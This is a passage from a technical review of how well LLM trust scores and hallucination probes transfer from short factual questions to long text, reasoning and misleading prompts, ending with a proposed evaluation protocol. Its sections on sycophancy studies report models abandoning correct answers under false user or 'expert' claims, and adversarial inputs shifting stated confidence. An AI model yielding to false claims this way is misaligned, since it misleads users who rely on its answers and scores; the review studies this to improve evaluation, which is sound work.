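The MATH column in the table is the most encouraging sign of transfer, because competition problems have no invented names or citations and none were in the training data. Obeso and colleagues used the highest token score in each solution to predict whether the final answer was right. The linear probe reached 0.845 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.864 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The trivia-trained probes of the previous section did barely better than chance on easier word problems, but they were given only the question, whereas these probes were given the whole solution.

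These probes were trained on both long and short factual answers, so the result doesn't show that training on short ones alone would have been enough. Solution length may also have improved the probes' results. The highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so longer solutions would tend to score higher. Harder problems probably get longer solutions, so even an uninformative probe could rank solutions better than chance. Obeso and colleagues don't report how well length alone would rank them. For the smaller model, semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe, but it required ten extra solutions per problem.

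### How many errors a reader would catch

On long answers, the LoRA probes caught about 70% of false entities at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the linear probes caught 58% to 65%. In a text with 100 entities, 20 of them false, a LoRA probe would flag 14 of the false entities, miss 6, and wrongly flag 8 true ones. More than a third of its warnings would be mistaken. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use.

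The 70% also counts only errors the labelling model had marked. In the test with planted errors, the model missed some errors by not marking them, but it never labelled a marked error as true. If a fifth of errors also went unmarked in real answers, and the probe caught none of those, the true figure would be about 56%.

The researchers also used the probes to interrupt the model on SimpleQA, the hard short questions described at the start. As soon as any token scored above 0.5, they stopped the answer and replaced it with "I don't know". For the larger Llama, accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76% to 19%. These figures imply that it gave fewer than half as many correct answers as before.

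The same experiment also gives some evidence about calibration, which AUROC doesn't measure. Every answer that got through had all its tokens scored at or below 0.5. If the highest score were a calibrated probability that the answer was false, at least half of these answers should have been right, but only 11% of Qwen2.5-7B's were. Without the probe, that model got 5.5% of its attempted questions right, so the low base rate may explain much of the calibration error. A probe like this would need recalibration on SimpleQA even if its ranking carried over perfectly.

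### Why a retest found almost no signal

Stacey and colleagues took the LoRA probes that Obeso and colleagues had released and ran them on ProbeDrift. These are the PRRs:

| Test set | Released probe | Probe trained on the test dataset | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| CoQA | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| TriviaQA | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| XSum | 0.01 | 0.32 | −0.13 |
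| CNN/DailyMail | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| PubmedQA | −0.05 | 0.39 | −0.01 |

The released probe did no better than chance on the three sets with longer outputs. Taken alone, this result seems to refute the claim that the probes work on long text.

But the TriviaQA result is suspicious, because the probe's training data included TriviaQA answers and the probe clearly beat token probabilities on that dataset in the original study. In the retest it scored little more than half as much as sequence probability. The original study's easier selection of questions may explain some of the difference. The models may also have differed. Obeso and colleagues built their probes for the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, while Stacey and colleagues label the retested model with the name they use elsewhere for the version without that training. If they did use that version, the probe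 was applied to hidden states unlike those it was trained on, which may also explain some of the failure on the longer sets.

The two studies also use different definitions of a false statement. The summaries in XSum and CNN/DailyMail have to agree with an article. If the article reports three deaths and the summary reports five, the probe would have to detect a conflict with the prompt, and knowledge of the world wouldn't help. A summary can also add a true fact that the article never mentions. Obeso and colleagues say that their method does not target contradictions with a supplied text, so the retest used the probes for a task they were not built for.

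Stacey and colleagues also scored each output as a whole. A summary can get every name and date right and still miss the point of the article, which would lower its score without giving the probe a factual error to detect. This can't be the whole explanation, because Obeso and colleagues scored entire MATH solutions this way and got good results.

The correctness function may matter just as much. The retest marked the outputs with AlignScore, which does not check individual facts online. AlignScore's marks on XSum agreed only weakly with a human reader's, and switching to GPT-5's marks could make a probe look much better on PubmedQA. Stacey and colleagues don't report results for the released probes under GPT-5's marks.

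The outputs described as "long" also differ greatly in length. ProbeDrift's longer outputs average 38 words, whereas Obeso and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens and asked for as much detail as possible. The retest is good evidence against using these probes on summaries without further testing, but much weaker evidence about multi-paragraph answers to factual questions, for which the HealthBench result is more relevant. Checking each entity in ProbeDrift's summaries against both the article and the web would show how much of the disagreement comes from the labels.

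### Asking the model, or asking it ten times

Someone who can't read a model's hidden states can instead ask it which of its sentences are false. Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence from the model's own answer and asked whether it contained a hallucination. For the two Llama models, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, even though the researchers made the long-answer task easier by excluding sentences that mixed true and false entities. Training the models to answer this question barely helped. The larger model judged its own answers better than the smaller one did, so current models may do better still.

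Stated confidence did no better in the study by Müller and colleagues, which covers 685,000 responses from 12 open models to science and mathematics questions. The answers were long, averaging 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic problems and 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models mostly stated one of a few high percentages, and among ordinary chat models these were unrelated to accuracy. Some reasoning models, notably OpenAI's gpt-oss, did slightly better on hard questions. P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether the answer was right or wrong, and recalibration can't fix a score that barely varies.

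A third method, claim-conditioned probability, scores each token by whether the model's likely alternatives to it would have changed the meaning, and multiplies the scores. In answers hundreds of tokens long, the product fell almost to zero whether the answer was right or wrong, much as sequence probability does.

Only agreement between samples worked well. Müller and colleagues drew ten responses to each prompt and measured confidence as the share that reached the same conclusion. This share matched accuracy closely across models and datasets. By contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues had found that step-by-step reasoning often spoiled this kind of calibration. The prompts may explain some of the difference. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each of the four options separately, and the three wrong options may be easy to reject.

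Although the responses are long, this study is closer to the reasoning experiments than to checking a biography for false statements. It graded only the final conclusion, so a response with a false statement in the middle counted as right if it ended correctly. Agreement is also easy to measure when every response ends in a number or a yes or no. Ten accurate biographies of the same person may mention different clubs, matches and dates, so a method that counts agreement would first have to identify which claims are about the same thing.

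## Trust scores under misleading and hostile prompts

Most of the prompts in the experiments so far simply asked for an answer. Real users also make typing mistakes, insist on things that are false, and sometimes try to make a system fail. Researchers call many such prompts adversarial, but they fall into four kinds:

- **Harmless rewording.** The question looks different but means the same, perhaps because of a typo or a translation.
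- **Selected questions.** Someone keeps the questions that models tend to get wrong. The writers of SimpleQA did this, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.
- **False claims and pressure.** A user tells the model that Virgil van Dijk scored the goal, or just says that its answer is wrong.
- **Optimised inputs.** An attacker searches for inputs on which the predictor gives wrong answers high scores or right answers low ones.

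### Calibrated on which inputs?

The earlier two-score predictor, for example, is perfectly calibrated on 1,000 trivia answers. It gives 0.90 to 540 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and 0.40 to 160 right answers and 240 wrong ones.

If we keep all 300 wrong answers but only 70 of the right ones, chosen without looking at the scores, accuracy drops from 70% to 19%. Only the base rate has changed, so the AUROC stays at about 0.79 and the correction given earlier repairs the probabilities. If we instead choose by score, and keep only the 60 wrong answers scored 0.90 and the 160 right answers scored 0.40, the same predictor ranks every wrong answer above every right one. Its AUROC is 0, its ECE is 0.68, and recalibration can't help.

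Calibration depends on the population of inputs, and an adversary chooses that population. A single average over a mixed test set mostly reflects how many hostile prompts the tester included. If hostile prompts make up 5% of the set, a predictor can fail on all of them and still get a good average. Testers need to report both the average and the worst case for each kind of attack.

One way to measure the worst case is to let $A(x_i)$ be the set of permitted versions of question $i$, such as its harmless rewordings, and to count only the version on which the predictor does worst. For the Brier score, this gives

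$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x'\in A(x_i)}\bigl(p(x')-y(x')\bigr)^2,$$

where $p$ and $y$ are the score and the outcome as before, now for the model's answer to version $x'$.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports this kind of worst case for answers rather than scores. It takes questions that a model had answered correctly, rewords each one several times, and counts a failure if any of five rewordings leads to a wrong answer. Larger models generally made fewer errors on a single rewording, but they still had a noticeable worst-case error rate. The worst-case rate can be much higher than the rate for a single rewording. If each rewording independently led to wrong answers on 5% of the questions, the model would get at least one of five rewordings wrong on about 23% of them.

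Trust scores need to be tested under attack separately from accuracy. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that attacks on image classifiers can make their confidence unreliable without changing their accuracy, even when the classifiers were trained to resist attacks on accuracy. It also derives an upper limit on the calibration error that an attacker can cause. *CalCErt* (2026) derives such limits for each confidence bin in medical image classification. Its limits hold for changes to an image up to a fixed numerical size, and it is much less obvious how to measure the size of a change to a sentence.

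### Typos, word order and translation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmless changes to a statement make it harder to tell from a language model whether the statement is true. They used ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their simplest dataset, True-False, consists of short statements about topics such as cities and animals. They made three more by pairing questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA (school science) and TruthfulQA with right and wrong answers.

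They altered the statements in five ways. They added one to five random typos, inserted stray punctuation, negated the statements, changed the word order (as in "Much to learn, you still have"), and machine-translated the text into French and Spanish. Negation reverses whether a statement is true, so they swapped the true and false labels on the negated statements.

For each altered version of a dataset, they trained two new probes, a linear one and a small neural network, on the hidden state at the last token. They also tested P(True). On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B.

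To compare such different alterations, Haller and colleagues measured how unusual each version of the text was for the model. Their measure is perplexity, which for a text of $N$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_{<i})\Bigr).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Each version of a dataset then becomes one point on a chart, with its average perplexity on one axis and its AUROC on the other, and the slope of a straight line through the points measures robustness. A slope of zero means that true and false statements are as easy to separate in odd text as in ordinary text. A negative slope means that they get harder to separate as the text gets odder. These are the slopes on True-False:

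| Model | Neural-network probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.71 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo-7B, before instruction training | −1.45 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-7B, after instruction training | −1.37 | −0.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

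All the slopes are negative, though Gemma-3-4B's are close to zero. A slope can be flat because the method couldn't separate the original statements, which leaves its AUROC little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left Llama-3.2-1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason, since its AUROC was only 0.59 on the original statements. A steep slope doesn't necessarily mean a large fall in AUROC. If odd text raises one model's perplexity less than another's, the same fall in AUROC can give it a steeper slope, which might be part of why the 70-billion-parameter Llama looks so fragile.

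The effect also depended on the type of alteration. For Llama-3.1-8B, typos and changes to punctuation or word order lowered the AUROC roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered it more, even though perplexity hardly rose. Negation lowered the AUROC of P(True) but had no effect on the two trained probes. Haller and colleagues had included negated statements in the training data for these probes. Some probes described earlier were trained on plain statements and mistook true for false when a statement contained "not", so their failure was in transferring from plain to negated statements.

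Poor transfer can't explain the low AUROC on misspelled or translated text, because Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on the altered text. The hidden states must contain a weaker signal, at least for probes like these, and relabelling some altered examples won't restore it. A probe trained on clean text and used on text full of typos would have this problem and possibly poor transfer too.

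In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction trained on the original TruthfulQA questions transferred poorly to paraphrased versions. Without retraining, its AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59, even when the paraphrase only swapped some words. But the direction came from models fine-tuned to give wrong answers, so it may not behave like a probe trained on natural mistakes.

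Haller and colleagues' study has some bearing on selected questions because it includes TruthfulQA. With Llama-3.1-8B, the slope for TruthfulQA was about the same as for the plain True-False statements, so questions about misconceptions were not especially sensitive to rewording. The slope for MMLU was much steeper, at −1.76 compared with −0.43 for True-False. The MMLU topics with the steepest slopes included school history, where the questions are about ten times as long as in most other topics.

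The study is limited as evidence about trust predictors, mainly because it used ready-made statements instead of a model's own answers and measured only ranking. Some of the alterations also may not be entirely harmless, since a typo in a name can remove information that a reader needs to judge the statement.

### A false claim can change the answer, the score or both

In *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025), the user makes a claim about a fact and the model has to agree or disagree. The benchmark uses 2,000 statements, all true according to a fact-checking dataset. One prompt includes "I know that this statement is factually correct", another replaces "correct" with "incorrect", and a third is neutral. The model also states its confidence from 0 to 100.

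Compared with the neutral prompt, accuracy usually rose when the user's claim was right and fell when it was wrong. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the rise was more than 35% and the fall was nearly 30%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only one of the seven models whose accuracy rose in both cases. For all seven, calibration error was lowest when the user was right and highest when the user was wrong. The difference was about 15 percentage points for Haiku and 68 for o3-mini.

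The calibration figures may reflect the model's answers more than its confidence. A model that always agreed with the user and always stated 90% confidence would be right only when the user was. Its calibration error would rise from 10 points when the user was right to 90 when the user was wrong, although its confidence never changed. A model that called every statement true would instead look impossible to mislead, because the benchmark contains no false statements.

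*PARROT*, by Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), separates the two effects better. It gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions of the MMLU type, first plainly and then with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as a physician who is "confident" that a wrong option is correct. For most of the models, it also recorded the probability of each option before and after the claim. These are the results for seven of them:

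| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, false claim | Right answers switched to the claimed one | Change in probability of right option | Change in probability of claimed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 4% | 92% | −0.33 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 18% | 74% | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 81% | 50% | 37% | −0.17 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 71% | 7% | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 6% | no data | no data |
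| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 76% | 3% | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 93% | 1% | about 0 | about 0 |

The fourth column comes from the study's counts of each kind of outcome. The study's headline measure, the follow rate, is less useful because it includes questions on which the model had already chosen the claimed option. For GPT-4.1, these made up 83 of the 133 answers counted as following the claim.

GPT-4 changed its answers after false claims, and was more confident in the wrong answers it then gave (95% on average) than in its right answers to the plain questions (87%). A cut-off of 0.9 chosen on plain questions would have let many of these errors through. GPT-4 was most easily misled on "global facts", the subject closest to trivia, where its follow rate was 98%, compared with 43% on elementary mathematics.

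The results don't give a usable calibration error, though, because the paper's ECE is close to zero for groups of answers that were all wrong and all highly confident. Standard ECE for those groups would be close to 1.

The score for an answer can also depend on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message, and this extra confidence worsened their calibration. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply deferred to users. It also suggests that presenting an answer as the user's when asking the model to score it could be a simple way to improve calibration.

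For some models, confidence before any pressure gives some warning of which answers will change. In AssertBench, o3-mini's average confidence under the neutral prompt was about 89% for facts on which it later held its position and 71% for those on which it changed its position. The difference was only three points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o-mini was more confident about the facts on which it changed its position. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 can switch answers even when its stated confidence is 98.9%.

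### When a user's claim should change the score

Users are sometimes right, so a good predictor shouldn't ignore their beliefs. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule as the standard and describes factual sycophancy as moving towards the user's belief more than the evidence justifies.

Suppose the answer "Wout Weghorst" has a calibrated score of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, and the user says it is wrong. If users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones, the odds fall to 4 to 3. The predictor should lower its score to 0.57, and the model should keep its answer. If users object to wrong answers ten times as often, the score should fall to 0.29, and the model should look for another answer. If they object equally often to both, the score should stay at 0.80.

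By this standard, PARROT is a little unfair. Its experts are always wrong, so the best policy is to ignore them. But a single prompt doesn't show this, and real physicians are often right about medicine, so some loss of confidence would be reasonable. *BASIL* (2025) deals with this by measuring how far a model's log-odds move when the prompt attributes a belief to a third party, and how much further they move when it attributes the belief to the user. It also checks whether these changes bring the model closer to or further from the Bayesian answer.

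Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured improper yielding and proper updating separately. When one of their models gave a right answer, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" When the model gave a wrong answer, it received a note with evidence for the right one. These are the averages over four datasets:

| Model | Right answers dropped under pressure | Wrong answers corrected, neutral note | Wrong answers corrected, same note as the user's claim |
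|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 54% | 40% |

The two Llama models were more likely to abandon a right answer when pressured without evidence than to correct a wrong one when shown evidence. All four models also used the evidence less when it was presented as the user's own claim, which is unexpected for models thought to be too deferential.

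Training a model to resist pressure can make it ignore evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, such training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of improper yielding by 33 percentage points, but also its rate of proper updating by 54 points. Training for both resistance and proper updating reduced the problem but did not remove it. Ma and colleagues measured only answers, so the effect on confidence is unknown. A trust predictor that ignores everything the user says has the same fault, but it will do very well on a test in which all the user claims are false.

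### Predictors fitted on short questions

AssertBench and PARROT tested only the model's own confidence, and Haller and colleagues retrained their probes. Two other studies come closer to testing how a predictor fitted on short questions performs when a user misleads the model.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked models short questions and then replied with one of eight kinds of criticism, from "Are you certain about that?" to an insult or a suggested alternative. They compared scores for the first answer with scores for the second. These are the ECEs for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA:

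| Predictor | First answer | Answer after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Stated confidence | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| P(True) | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Probe trained on all turns pooled | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Probe trained turn by turn | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The two probes are small neural networks trained on the same conversations, which included the criticism, but with different targets. The pooled probe learned to match the accuracy of similarly scored answers across the whole dataset, and the other learned to match it separately at each turn of the conversation. The pooled probe was badly calibrated after the first criticism, but a tester who looked only at its ECE over all turns together would have missed this, because that figure was only 0.08.

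The turn-by-turn probe stayed well calibrated after criticism, and did almost as well when Zhang and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on two other sets of short questions. But its training and test conversations used the same eight kinds of criticism, so the result shows that a probe can stay well calibrated under the kinds of criticism it was trained on. The comparison did not include a probe trained only on questions without criticism, which is what most people would have.

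A simpler remedy is to hide the criticism when scoring the second answer. Zhang and colleagues showed the model only the original question and that answer. With average token probability, this lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.08 for Llama and from 0.33 to 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B. But hiding the user's message also hides any real evidence in it.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of transfer. The researchers fitted a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B using short yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and then used it unchanged in the middle of conversations. For each question, they supplied both possible answers and checked which one the probe scored higher.

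A first version of the probe scored false answers above true ones once the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation gave two examples of wrong answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, and the new probe worked on them. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe again scored false answers above true ones on questions about chakras, but it still worked on general science questions.

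Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. The failure is hard to notice because checking the probe with ordinary trivia during the conversation would have shown almost nothing wrong. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the hidden states change with the role the model is playing. In a scripted debate about whether language models are conscious, the probe's verdicts switched back and forth with the speaker. A clearly fictional story had much less effect.

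The study covers only a few conversations, and some of its questions, such as those about machine consciousness, have no agreed answer. The reversal was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter version. Still, adding one kind of misleading prompt to the training data did not protect the probe against another.

### Attacks aimed at the score

Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* that deliberate attacks can substantially change the confidence that language models state. This study, too, is about the model's own confidence, not a predictor trained on short questions.

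Results for optimised inputs need more context than results for typos or false claims, because the attacker can adapt. A fixed collection of known attacks gives only a lower limit on the damage, since a predictor that resists all of them may still fail against someone who can see its scores and keep trying. A worst-case result should therefore include what the attacker knew and how many attempts they had.

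## An evaluation that would test transfer, and how to read its results

None of the studies described so far validated one trust predictor on short factual questions and then tested it on code, multi-step reasoning, long factual text and misleading prompts. Srey, Wu and colleagues (*From Signals to Transfer*, 2026) came closest for long text. They trained probes on benchmarks with short or multiple-choice answers and applied them to single claims in long texts on 500 subjects, such as people, cities and films. They compared these probes with probes trained on a limited number of labelled claims from long texts, and with methods that need no training. The benchmark-trained probes kept some useful signal and were competitive with both, although results varied between settings.

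A full test would make the same comparisons on all four target tasks, and would measure calibration and thresholds as well as ranking.

### The protocol

1. Train and calibrate the predictor on short factual questions and set a threshold that gives 95% accuracy on them. Then freeze everything, including the layer and tokens that a probe reads.
2. Collect outputs from the same version of the same model on the four target tasks, plus answers to some new short questions as a check.
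3. Decide for each task what a single score refers to and what counts as correct, then mark the outputs.
4. Score the outputs with the frozen predictor, without any adjustment. Report AUROC, ECE and the Brier score for each task, and the accuracy of the outputs above the threshold.
5. Recalibrate the predictor on about 200 marked outputs from the target task, and measure again on the rest.
6. Train a new predictor of the same design on marked outputs from the target task. Its AUROC shows roughly how well such a predictor can do there.

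Freezing the layer matters because choosing it using target answers can overstate a probe's performance, as happened on GSM8K. Campos and colleagues avoided this by choosing layers using only source data. They also did not split programs for the same problem between the training and test data.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that 200 marked outputs are often enough for step 5. They recalibrated the token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the marks. Fifty examples were enough to reduce calibration error substantially. Easier datasets needed more, because a small random sample of mostly right answers contains few confident errors. For example, if a model is right 95% of the time, 200 outputs contain only about ten errors.

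The same 200 outputs could instead train a new predictor, so it's worth running step 6 twice, once with those 200 and once with as many examples as the original predictor had. Srey and colleagues found that linear probes became useful with 128 to 256 marked examples and gained only modestly from more. Subramani and colleagues found that on a tool-calling task, in which the model has to call the right software functions, hidden-state classifiers trained on 25 marked outputs were more useful than sequence probability recalibrated on 1,000. If 200 marked outputs produce a good new predictor, there is little reason to recalibrate a transferred one that ranks outputs worse.

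### What to mark on each task

| Target task | What gets a score | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Code | One complete program | It passes all the tests, including extra ones for unusual inputs |
| Multi-step reasoning | One complete solution | The final answer matches the reference |
| Long factual text | One claim | Evidence from a search supports it |
| Misleading prompts | One short answer | It matches the reference, by the same rule as on the source task |

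For code and reasoning, the model should make several attempts at each problem, because computing the within-problem AUROC requires both right and wrong outputs for the same problem.

A predictor trained on whole short answers has no obvious way to score one claim in a page of text, so the tester has to choose a rule for doing this, such as averaging the hidden states over the claim's tokens before applying a probe. The tester has to choose the rule in step 1, because trying several on the target data would amount to fitting the predictor to that data. Recording which texts contain no errors also helps readers who want a score for the whole text.

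For misleading prompts, the tester can ask each short question in four ways: plainly, with harmless rewording, with a true claim from the user, and with a false one. The subject and the marking stay the same as on the source task, so any change comes from the prompt. The report should include the worst case for each kind of prompt as well as the average.

Simple word-overlap measures are a poor way to grade outputs. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* found that one such measure, ROUGE-L, depends heavily on length and favours short answers. Srey and colleagues got higher AUROCs from probes trained on a judging model's grades than from probes trained on ROUGE or AlignScore. People still need to check a sample by hand, which can take more work than expected. When Stacey and colleagues compared pairs of SciQ answers, 81% of the pairs showed no difference in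 quality, so getting 50 usable comparisons took about 260 pairs.

### Baselines, and changing one thing at a time

Four baselines show whether the predictor is worth having:

- **Sequence probability**, divided by length or averaged over tokens when outputs are long. On reasoning tasks, the average should cover the whole response. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset that Ma and colleagues tried, this gave a lower ECE than averaging over the final answer alone.
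- **Output length.** *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) fits a straight line relating output quality to length for translation, question answering and summarization. The same fit on the target task gives a predictor that uses nothing else.
- **Question difficulty**, taken from the benchmark's own labels or from how often another model succeeds.
- **The base rate**, given as the score for every output.

If the predictor is recalibrated on 200 marked outputs, the baselines should be too. Otherwise the predictor may score better only because of the recalibration.

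Based on their ProbeDrift experiments, Stacey and colleagues recommend including strong baselines, namely a score based on token probabilities and a small neural network on a middle layer. They also recommend testing both small and large shifts, reusing test sets from earlier papers, covering both short and long outputs, and publishing negative results. Their own tests measured only ranking, so a test of transfer also needs to cover calibration and thresholds. Their smaller version of ProbeDrift, with three test sets and two kinds of shift, gave average results within 0.1 PRR of the full version, so a first test can be small.

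A move from trivia to code changes length, subject and difficulty together. Three smaller experiments can separate them:

- To change only length, ask for the same fact in a few words and in a paragraph. The model could name the Dutch player who scored against Argentina, or describe the match, with only the claim about the scorer marked in both cases.
- To change only the subject, move from football to medicine while keeping short answers and choosing questions that the model gets right equally often.
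- To change only difficulty, keep the subject and the length of the answers, and use questions that another model finds harder.

If the predictor passes all three tests but fails on code, the cause is probably something specific to code or a combination of changes.

The tester should also run the transfer in reverse, training on each target task and testing on short questions. If a predictor trained on code works on trivia but one trained on trivia fails on code, then both tasks share a signal that training on trivia missed. Moran and Whiting found such an asymmetry with a classifier trained on models' written reasoning about whether they could answer a question. Its AUROC was 0.67 when trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, and tested on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, but only 0.51 in the other direction.

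Ma and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in recalibration. A function fitted to Llama's answers on GSM8K lowered ECE on a harder version of the dataset by 0.209, but one fitted on the harder version raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. Llama was right 82% of the time on GSM8K and 35% on the harder set, so a correction learned on the hard questions was far too strong for the easy ones. Even where transfer helped, ECE was still about 0.41, so calibration can improve and remain poor.

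### Whether a 95% threshold still gives 95%

Suppose a threshold accepts 200 short answers and 190 of them are right. The measured accuracy is 95%, but the true accuracy could plausibly be 92%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends setting thresholds with a safety margin, such as a Clopper–Pearson bound. This bound is the accuracy at which a tester would see so few errors only 5% of the time. For the bound to be 95% or higher, the tester needs at least 59 accepted answers. With exactly 59, all must be right, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. With 500, at most 16 can be wrong.

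The paper also suggests statistical tests that detect whether new data differ from the old. These are a simple way to warn of a possible problem, but they would nearly always detect a difference between trivia and code, even if the predictor still worked.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested such a threshold after changing the prompt. They set it to allow 10% errors when Qwen3-4B answered multiple-choice science questions. With the original prompt, the model answered 87% of the questions and got 7.3% of those wrong. With a prompt that asked it to reason first, and the same threshold, it answered 67% and got 20.3% of those wrong. Setting a new threshold on answers to the new prompt reduced errors to 6.7%, but the model answered only 36% of the questions. Rewording the prompt in a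 formal style had little effect.

A harder mix of questions had a similar effect. When the share of hard questions rose from a third to a half, errors exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials. Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by Qwen's own confidence, which might have exaggerated the effect, but the figure was still 31% when they used another model's confidence. Even with no change, errors exceeded the limit in 11% of trials instead of the intended 5%. A tester should therefore confirm the threshold on the new short questions from step 2 before blaming a failure on poor transfer.

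Thresholds can also become too strict, so the report should give the share of outputs accepted along with their accuracy. One threshold set for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult exam questions, let the model answer only 29% of the science questions. A threshold set on 500 marked science answers let it answer 70%, and one set on 100 let it answer 56%. With 25 marked answers, no threshold could meet the 10% limit, because even a sample with no errors needs at least 29 answers to meet it.

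Salem and colleagues also applied a threshold set on Natural Questions to TriviaQA, another set of short factual questions. The models then answered nothing, and Salem and colleagues conclude that the two sets are incompatible. But the models also answered nothing when the threshold was set on 500 marked TriviaQA answers, so this failure can't be due to transfer.

In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on LongFact kept errors on FActScore roughly at the intended levels. Both datasets consist of long factual text, so moving between them is a much smaller change than moving from short questions to long text.

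### How useful the scores are for decisions

None of the usual measures takes into account how costly it is to accept a wrong output. Subramani and colleagues therefore proposed EURO, short for "expected utility renormalized by the oracle". EURO depends on the benefit *g* and the cost *c* only through the acceptance threshold given at the start, $u=c/(g+c)$. If $R$ outputs are right and $W$ are wrong, and the user accepts $R_a$ of the right ones and rejects $W_r$ of the wrong ones, then

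$$\mathrm{EURO}(u)=\frac{(1-u)\,R_a+u\,W_r}{(1-u)\,R+u\,W}.$$

A perfect predictor gets 1, and one that leads to the wrong decision every time gets 0.

Six of the ten scored answers from the beginning are right. At $u=0.5$, the user accepts seven answers, five of them right, and rejects two of the four wrong ones, so EURO is $(2.5+1)/(3+2)=0.70$. Halving every score would make the user reject every answer and lower EURO to 0.40. Unlike AUROC, EURO therefore penalises bad calibration when it leads to worse decisions.

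Subramani and colleagues also average EURO over all values of $u$ to get a single score, AUC-EURO. For the ten answers this is 0.82. The useless predictor that always outputs the base rate, 0.6, gets 0.76, so AUC-EURO means little unless it is reported next to the base-rate predictor's score. For example, on summaries of scientific papers, every predictor they tested, including the raw sequence probability, averaged 0.92 in the high-stakes range, where $u$ is above two-thirds. Rejecting every summary would score about the same if three in ten counted as right.

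The denominator depends on the base rate, so we can use EURO to compare two predictors on the same outputs but not one predictor across tasks. If the users' losses are known, EURO at the corresponding $u$ is more informative than the average.

### How many outputs the test needs

With 200 right and 200 wrong outputs, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about ±0.05. With 50 of each, it is about ±0.10. The interval's width depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, so 400 outputs of which only 20 are wrong also give about ±0.10. A judging model in the ProbeDrift study marked 93% of SciQ answers right, so it would take nearly 2,900 such answers to get 200 wrong ones.

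The tester can randomly discard surplus correct outputs when computing AUROC. ECE, the Brier score and the accuracy above the threshold depend on the base rate, so computing them requires the natural mix of correct and incorrect outputs.

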